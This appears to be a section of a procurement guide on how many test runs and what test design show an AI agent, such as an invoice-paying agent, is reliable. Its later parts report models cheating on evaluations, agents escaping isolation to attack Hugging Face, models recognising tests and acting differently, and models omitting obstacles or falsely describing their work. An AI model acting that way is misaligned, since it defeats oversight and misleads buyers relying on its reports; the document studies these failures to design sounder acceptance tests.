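
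## How many successful test runs show that failures are rare?

Neither OMB nor the Pentagon's test manual sets the number of test runs, so a buyer has to calculate it from the failure rate it will tolerate and the confidence it wants.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest acceptance rule is that the agent must complete n runs without a failure. Suppose the agent fails at a true rate p and the runs are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the odds of a failure in another. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, an agent that fails at rate p should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

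> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact number of runs needed for each failure rate, and the number of wrong payments that rate would mean for an agency that handles 40,000 invoices a year.

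| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 800 |
| 1% | 299 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 |

If the invoice agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 100 wrong payments in 100,000. That is an upper limit, and the agent may never make a wrong payment. But an agent that makes one wrong payment in every 3,000 runs on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test.

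Smaller tests can miss much higher failure rates. An agency that runs 500 test invoices and sees no errors can rule out only error rates above about 0.6%, or 240 wrong payments a year. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines rules for letting agents act with less review, calculates that ten clean runs cannot distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. If a person approved each action during those runs, the clean record also partly reflects the reviewer's skill.

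A buyer who accepts less confidence needs fewer test runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software, needs about 45 failure-free trials to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number is 59.

The same arithmetic applies to developers' reports. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed none of the misbehaviour under test in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%.

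Checking the runs often costs more than making them. If payment officers spend half an hour on each invoice, checking 2,995 invoices takes about 1,500 hours. To check that the agent never pays an account missing from the supplier register, software can compare the payment log with the register, so even 29,956 runs may be affordable. But if the checks catch only 80% of wrong payments, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

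### Allowing a few failures

As with the radios, a zero-failure rule rejects many good products. Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer. Passing the test in any row of this table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

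Allowing one failure adds 174 runs to the test, but the chance of rejecting an agent ten times better than required falls from 26% to 8%. The contractor gains most from this, so it could reasonably pay for the extra runs.

The buyer must choose the row before testing starts. If a vendor may retake the 299-run test whenever it fails, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the vendor repairs the agent after a failure, the earlier clean runs tested the old version, so the count should start again.

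The claim that the invoice agent makes at least 98% of decisions correctly is easier to test. A random sample of 500 invoices supports it if the agent gets no more than four wrong. But an agent that is 99% accurate has only a 44% chance of passing this test, so a vendor whose agent is only slightly better than 98% accurate should want a larger sample.

### Stopping early

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that needs fewer runs on average. The buyer chooses a failure rate it would accept and a higher one it would reject, say 0.2% and 1%. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the failure rate were 1% by their probability if it were 0.2%. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and a failure multiplies it by 5. For a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, the buyer accepts the system once the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects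 it once the ratio reaches 19.

Under this rule, the agency accepts the invoice agent after 366 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 200 runs to the total required. The agency rejects the agent if it fails twice within the first 36 runs. The test takes about 550 runs on average for an agent with a 0.2% failure rate and about 330 for one with a 1% rate. A fixed-length test with the same risks needs 913 runs and allows four failures.

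Until the ratio reaches one of its limits, the tester does not know enough to decide. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. In its example, an agent must succeed 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the lower limit on its success rate is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. A contract should specify what follows such a verdict, such as a further batch of runs at the vendor's expense.

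Wald's test requires the buyer to follow a stopping rule fixed in advance, but newer "anytime-valid" methods let the buyer stop at any time. For example, a tester could start with $1 and bet that each run will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the agent failed in exactly 1% of runs, so a 99-cent stake wins 1 cent. If the agent fails that often or more, the tester cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning the $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. A tester who reaches $20 can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

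A tester who stakes everything on each run reaches $20 after 299 clean runs, the same number as the zero-failure test requires, but loses all the money if one run fails. Staking half takes 595 clean runs, and each failure adds another 138. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that this kind of test works even if the runs are not independent, because it needs only the assumption under test, that each run has at least the stated chance of failing, whatever happened before. The method suits a buyer that receives results every day and may need to decide early.

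### Errors over 20 steps

A vendor may offer evidence about single steps, such as 99% accuracy in choosing the right tool. If all 20 steps in a run had to succeed, and each did so independently 99% of the time, the whole run would succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Under the same assumptions, the 98% accuracy claimed for the invoice agent would require each step to fail only about once in 1,000 attempts.

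Real steps do not behave like this. The failed search at step 4 added only one step to the invoice agent's run, but looking up the wrong supplier at step 3 would have made most of the later steps wrong too. An error in the payment at step 18 would cost money immediately. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the context built up by earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply to steps. The buyer avoids this problem by counting whole runs.

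Multiplying probabilities can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the invoice agent misses a changed bank account in 1% of forged invoices, and a second check by the same model also misses 1%. If the misses were independent, one forgery in 10,000 would get through both checks, but if both miss the same ones because the scans are blurred, one in 100 gets through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example, in which every attempt succeeds if a hidden common cause is present, which has probability r, and fails otherwise. Two stages then both succeed with probability r, while multiplication gives r².

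Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study evaluations that start an agent at each stage of a dangerous task and test whether it gets any further. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then under their assumptions these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support that claim for only ten attempts. An invoice agent that keeps its memory between runs may be closer to the second case, which is another reason to clear the memory.

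### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Agent A fails at random in 10% of its runs. Agent B always fails on the same 10% of invoices and never on the others.

| Result on a typical invoice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Correct at least once in three runs | 99.9% | 90% |
| Correct in all three runs | 73% | 90% |

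Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works. An agency cannot do that with payments, because a wrong payment may have left the account before the next try. A vendor that advertises a 99.9% success rate may be reporting pass@3, so the contract should specify the single-run rate.

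The gap between pass@k and pass^k grows with k. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. The agent's pass@8 is 100%, but its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failures. The 2.2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten trials. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would complete eight independent runs in a row about 17% of the time.

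In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, minimising randomness where the developer allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, and stronger models have appeared since, but the inconsistency between runs is a good reason to run some test invoices more than once.

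Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails at random or on the same tasks each time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed every task in one category at least once in three attempts. In another category, GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on every task it got right once. Taking a majority vote over several runs can correct random failures like Agent A's, but Agent B would give the same wrong answer each time.

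### Repeated and related tasks

Repeating invoices reveals inconsistency, but it adds less evidence about the failure rate than new invoices would. Suppose a tester runs 300 invoices ten times each. If results on the same invoice tend to agree, the 3,000 runs are worth fewer independent ones:

> effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per invoice, and ρ measures how strongly results on the same invoice agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.55%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 300.

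A test with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is therefore to count invoices rather than runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related and surprising result for self-driving cars, that observing some failures can eventually allow more confidence in a car's reliability. A likely reason is that testers can see whether failures come in clusters only when some occur.

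Invoices can also be related without being identical. If 3,000 invoices come from 60 suppliers, and each supplier uses one layout, a layout that the agent misreads could affect 50 invoices. The tester avoids this problem by drawing invoices at random from the whole intake. The rule of three then works even if the agent fails on every file longer than 50 pages, because long files enter the sample at random.

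### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Random sampling finds failures slowly when most invoices are easy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that models' failures cluster on a few inputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model involved the fraction 2/7.

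They used these clusters to choose better tests. They started with random inputs, noted which produced failures, and sampled more inputs like those. They then weighted each result to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to get equally precise results. It also revealed differences that ordinary scores don't show. For example, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

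Suppose 2% of an agency's invoices have long files, and the tester makes them half of a 1,000-run test. The agent fails on 50 of the 500 long files, or 10%, and on none of the others, so its estimated overall failure rate is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 20 long files and two failures, too few for a good estimate. The 500 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.6% on ordinary invoices. Oversampling gives a better estimate of a weakness the tester has found, but less evidence about other cases.

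Reichherzer and colleagues' method changes the model instead of the inputs. Developers often give a model extra training to suppress a failure. The method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each next piece of text before and after that training, then pushes the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count. It uses those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the altered model gets closer to the real one.

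With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. One of the other four was about eight times too low, a serious error for a safety claim. The evidence comes from short coding tasks on one small model. The tester also needs the full text probabilities from both versions, which an agency will seldom have, but it could ask the developer to run the method.

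Neither method estimates the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a classic estimate of this chance, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs show five kinds of failure and three of these occurred only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 3 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than the one from the classic method corrected for repeated checks. It would help an agency that can block each failure it finds and is mainly worried about those it has not seen.

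### Why testing cannot show ultra-low failure rates

Some systems must fail far less often than any of these tests can show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

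They also rejected the popular shortcut of having three teams write separate versions of a program and taking a majority vote. The shortcut relies on the versions' errors being independent, so that they almost never coincide. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as it would for a single program.

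Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than they run in service. For the same one-in-a-billion target, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing. One that receives a single input a day needs about 16 months, if each test takes a tenth of a second. An invoice agent is closer to the slow system, because many copies of it can process test invoices at once. The agency would probably run short of invoices before it ran short of time. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, it would need about 3 million runs without a failure, or 75 years of invoices at its normal intake.

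Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier beliefs about a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a number of hours without failing has an even chance of running as long again. If we count runs instead of hours, a system with 3,000 clean runs has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without a failure, but only a 7% chance of processing a year's 40,000 invoices without one.

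Software may still be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But it is difficult to know that software is this reliable before it has been used for years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard for safety-related electronics recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

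### Adding earlier evidence

Buyers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete set of prior probabilities, which few buyers could justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the system already meets an ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least:

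> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad system fails barely more often than p, so the bad system is as hard as possible to detect.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Under the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million such miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

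Suppose the agency wants to show that the invoice agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the ambitious goal is 0.001%. If the agency is 90% confident before testing that the agent meets the ambitious goal, it needs 755 failure-free runs instead of 2,995, but if it is only 10% confident, it needs 5,191.

The result then depends on where the 90% comes from. A vendor's record is weak evidence for it. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer that has succeeded in all n earlier projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, which is 86% after five projects. Few vendors could show even one agent that fails only once in 100,000 runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying instead on a simple safety component that engineers can verify separately. For payments, this might be a fixed rule that blocks payments to any account missing from the register, although it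 would support only the claim about unknown accounts.

The method also has limits that protect the buyer. Failure-free testing, however long, cannot support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe one. Failures also increase the amount of testing required. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical one.

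Poor records can make even a cautious calculation unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An agency should therefore record wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately.

### The mix of tasks

Every limit in this section holds only for the distribution of tasks the tester sampled from. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 5% of long files and never on short ones. If long files are 2% of invoices, the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If a new supplier raises their share to 40%, the rate becomes 2%, although the agent has not changed. A larger sample of the old mix would not have revealed this increase. Increasing the sample size also cannot show whether an agent behaves the same way in service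 as in a test.

Evidence from an old mix keeps some value, but not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a self-driving car that moves to a new and probably easier setting and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84% to 90%, and more old evidence would add little.

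The buyer can depend less on the mix of cases by testing important categories separately. If the agent's failure rate is below 1% in every category, such as long files or foreign invoices, its overall rate is also below 1%, whatever each category's share. But if the buyer tests ten categories at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one of the 1% limits is wrong could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the buyer needs 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 528 runs without a failure per category, or 5,280 in all.

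## Will an agent behave in service as it did in the acceptance test?

Even 5,280 clean runs support a claim about service only if the test resembles service. A test is valid when its result holds for the behaviour the buyer cares about. The result may not hold if the tasks, scoring or configuration are wrong, or if staff trust the agent too much. Unlike a radio under inspection, an agent may also react to the test itself.

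### Unrepresentative tasks and leaked answers

People who write test tasks tend to make them tidy or deliberately difficult, and neither kind matches a normal week's work. A test can also realistically simulate the wrong job. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security systems, when its real job will be a different kind of security work. The result could mislead the company even if the model never identified it as a test.

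OpenAI has measured how much representative tasks help predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the new model's release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Testing with difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, predicted it in only 7 of the 13. For smaller changes, assuming that the old rate would continue usually gave a better estimate than either method.

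A buyer can apply the same idea to its own records. OpenAI explains that outside evaluators usually cannot see real conversations because they are private. An agency, however, already holds its past invoices. It should draw a random sample of them and have payment officers decide the right answers again, since the old decisions include errors that nobody caught. It can then add invoices with rare problems and report the results for those separately.

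Test tasks lose much of their value once the answers are available. A developer may have trained the model on them, or the agent may look them up during the test. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers online, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. M-25-22's rule on keeping test data from vendors reduces this risk. To check for a leak, the agency can write new invoices of the same type and difficulty. If the agent gets 99% of the old ones right but only 93% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

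Past records cannot cover problems that have not happened yet, such as a new kind of forgery.

### Faulty scoring

Faulty scoring can pass an agent that failed the task or fail one that did it well. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, some tasks could be passed without the skill being tested, or could not be passed even with it. In seven, the scoring did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives some of the faults.

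| Benchmark | Agent's work | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Airline customer service | Counts doing nothing as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Lets the agent change the files that score it | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tries too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
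| WebArena | Using websites | Ignores irrelevant additions to an answer, and uses an AI judge that nobody checked | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld | Operating a web browser | Relies on live websites that later changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The benchmarks' owners may have fixed these faults since 2025, but an agency that writes its own test could easily repeat them. An invoice agent that never paid anyone would pass every test in which the invoice should be refused. It would also perfectly satisfy the forbidden-action claim, because it would never send money to an unknown account. The agency should therefore require the same version of the agent to meet both the forbidden-action claim and the accuracy claim.

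One of the two main ways to score a run is a state check, which compares the agency's records after the run with the records a correct run would leave, such as the right sum in the right account. It is cheap, and the agent's own description of its work cannot influence it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check accept every correct outcome, look for changes to records the agent should have left alone, and be complex enough that an agent cannot pass by luck. For the invoice agent, looking for unwanted changes would reveal a correct payment that also overwrote another supplier's bank details.

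A state check would miss an agent that skipped its search of the branch offices but still paid the right sum. To catch that, the agency has to grade the trace. But a strict grader might fail an agent just for searching the branch offices before the main warehouse. A person also needs several minutes to read 20 steps. An AI judge is faster, but the agency should first measure how often its grades match those of payment officers, and how often it gives the same trace the same grade when run again.

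Good test design can make some trace grading unnecessary. Suppose the tester prepares two versions of the chairs invoice, one in which the last ten chairs arrived at a branch office and one in which they never arrived. An agent that skips the search sees the same file in both cases, so it will probably make the same decision twice and get one of them wrong. The state check then catches the skipped search.

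The agency should also test its scoring before it tests the agent. It can score a program that refuses every invoice, one that pays every invoice, and one that follows the officers' answers. Only the third should pass. Zhu and colleagues found a fault in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, when agents in trial runs kept succeeding at one type of attack. The fault was a shortcut in the test network, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Trial runs like these cannot reveal mistakes in the officers' answers, which is one reason to have two officers decide each invoice separately.

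### Differences between the tested agent and the delivered one

A vendor wants its agent to do well in the acceptance test and to be cheap to run afterwards, so it might test the agent with a large reasoning budget and deliver it with a small one. The agent took 20 steps to process the chairs invoice. If the vendor tested it without a step limit but delivered it with a limit of 15, the agent would stop before it reached the payment.

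*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned more, although the effect varied a lot between models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, believes that the instructions in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats.

The tools in a test can differ from the real ones by accident. In the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues made their worst forecast for a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one, especially in how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been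 a factor of about 2.5.

Testers sometimes change the configuration on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with open internet access and without the developers' safety filters to measure the most a capable attacker could do. This setup is sensible for measuring dangerous abilities, but an acceptance test has to measure the product the agency will receive.

The contract can list everything that must stay the same, including the model and scaffold versions, the tools, the standing instructions, the reasoning setting, the memory, and the limits on steps and spending. The agency can then require the scaffold to record these settings in every run, in the test and in service. Recording helps only with settings that someone reports correctly, so an unannounced change to a vendor-hosted model remains a risk. The dummy payment tool should copy the real one's delays and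 error messages as well as its confirmations.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

Developers often train agents by rewarding runs that pass an automatic check, so an agent can learn to pass checks in ways nobody intended. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system while staying within stated rules. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

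Newer results vary a great deal between models. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models gamed the scoring across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer should therefore ask how often a model games scoring before choosing one for its agent.

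Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. An agency should decide before testing that a run counts as a failure if the agent exploits a flaw in the test, because the vendor will have good reason to argue otherwise afterwards.

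The most serious case so far began in a July 2026 test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, access to its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

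The trouble often started when a mistake in the benchmark made a task impossible and the agents looked for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They also wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would check how they had reached their answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

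The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and gave OpenAI the right to remove confidential details. The case also does not show how often a commercial agent would behave this way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. But the released GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

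For a buyer, the incident suggests several precautions:

- **Solve every task first.** A person or a simple program should confirm that each task has a permitted solution. AISI had a similar problem with a task it had misconfigured, when a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.
- **Let the agent give up.** The agent needs an approved way to report that it cannot finish a task, and the scoring should reward it for doing so when that is true.
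- **Keep the scoring out of reach.** The answers, the scoring software and the official record of each run should be on systems that the agent cannot open or change.
- **Protect the test like a live system.** The test copy of the invoice agent should have no password or connection that could reach the real payment system, and runs should not share storage.
- **Watch while the test runs.** On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems, and staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes.

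Some cheating will probably still escape notice. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and treats the cheating rates from its automatic monitor as lower limits.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent can also behave differently in a test without exploiting anything, because the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists clues such as inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. In the invoice test, the clues might be suppliers with invented names, or a dummy payment tool that returns the same confirmation number every time.

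Current models recognise tests fairly well when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 746 records of both. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

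These results show what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. But a model can notice a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

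Recognising a test matters to a buyer only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In several experiments, testers told models that they were in an evaluation, and the models behaved better:

- *WARP* tested agents that use a web browser, and attackers' hidden instructions succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often on one benchmark.
- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, and the bias fell for almost all of them.
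- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs on one task instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author describes these results as very tentative.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined whether agents took notice of warnings they met during long tasks. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real situations, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

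The likely explanation is that the models tried to work out what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it concerned resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, while stating the right or wrong purpose changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

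An acceptance test could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose the invoice agent skips necessary searches in 2% of real runs, but in only 0.1% of runs that it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of the test runs, the measured rate will be about 0.29%. The agency would then expect about 116 skipped searches a year, but 800 would occur. The test could be too pessimistic if the agent treated a run as a likely fraud test and refused valid invoices that it would have paid in service.

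Such a test may still help the agency choose between bidders. In OpenAI's comparison, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But an acceptance test depends on the absolute failure rate, which is less reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A contract should provide for that possibility, for example by allowing a second test under more realistic conditions.

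A buyer's main remedy is to make the test realistic. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The agency can check its own test as *EvalDetectBench* does, by asking the model to separate records of test runs from records of real ones. If the model does little better than guessing, the agency has less reason to worry that it will recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two further remedies, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested, but these are mostly up to the developer.

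The agency also has to update its tests regularly because, as OpenAI warns, a test that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a very realistic test has to keep real payments from going out, and a capable model may find signs of that.

### People who trust the agent too much

Many agencies will have a clerk approve the agent's decisions. The agent ends each run with a clear, confident note, and most of its decisions are right. After a few hundred correct payments, the clerk may skim the note and click "approve" without checking the decision carefully.

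Psychologists studied overreliance on automation long before language models existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when their other instruments contradicted it.

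Specialists can make the same mistake with AI agents. peralice, who studies cheating by models, at first took Fable 5.2's false account of its own work as a sign that the grading software had made an error. A closer look at the code showed that the model had cheated. Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A clerk who reads "delivery confirmed" in such a report would not know that the agent had failed to open one of the delivery notes.

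In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The agency therefore cannot work out the joint error rate from separate tests of the agent and the clerks.

A buyer can measure the joint error rate of clerks and the agent by dividing a random sample of invoices among clerks alone, the agent alone, and clerks who see the agent's decision. The Pentagon wants the same comparison from Mystic Depot. Testers have to plant some errors in the agent's decisions, because the agent may make too few of its own to measure how well clerks catch them.

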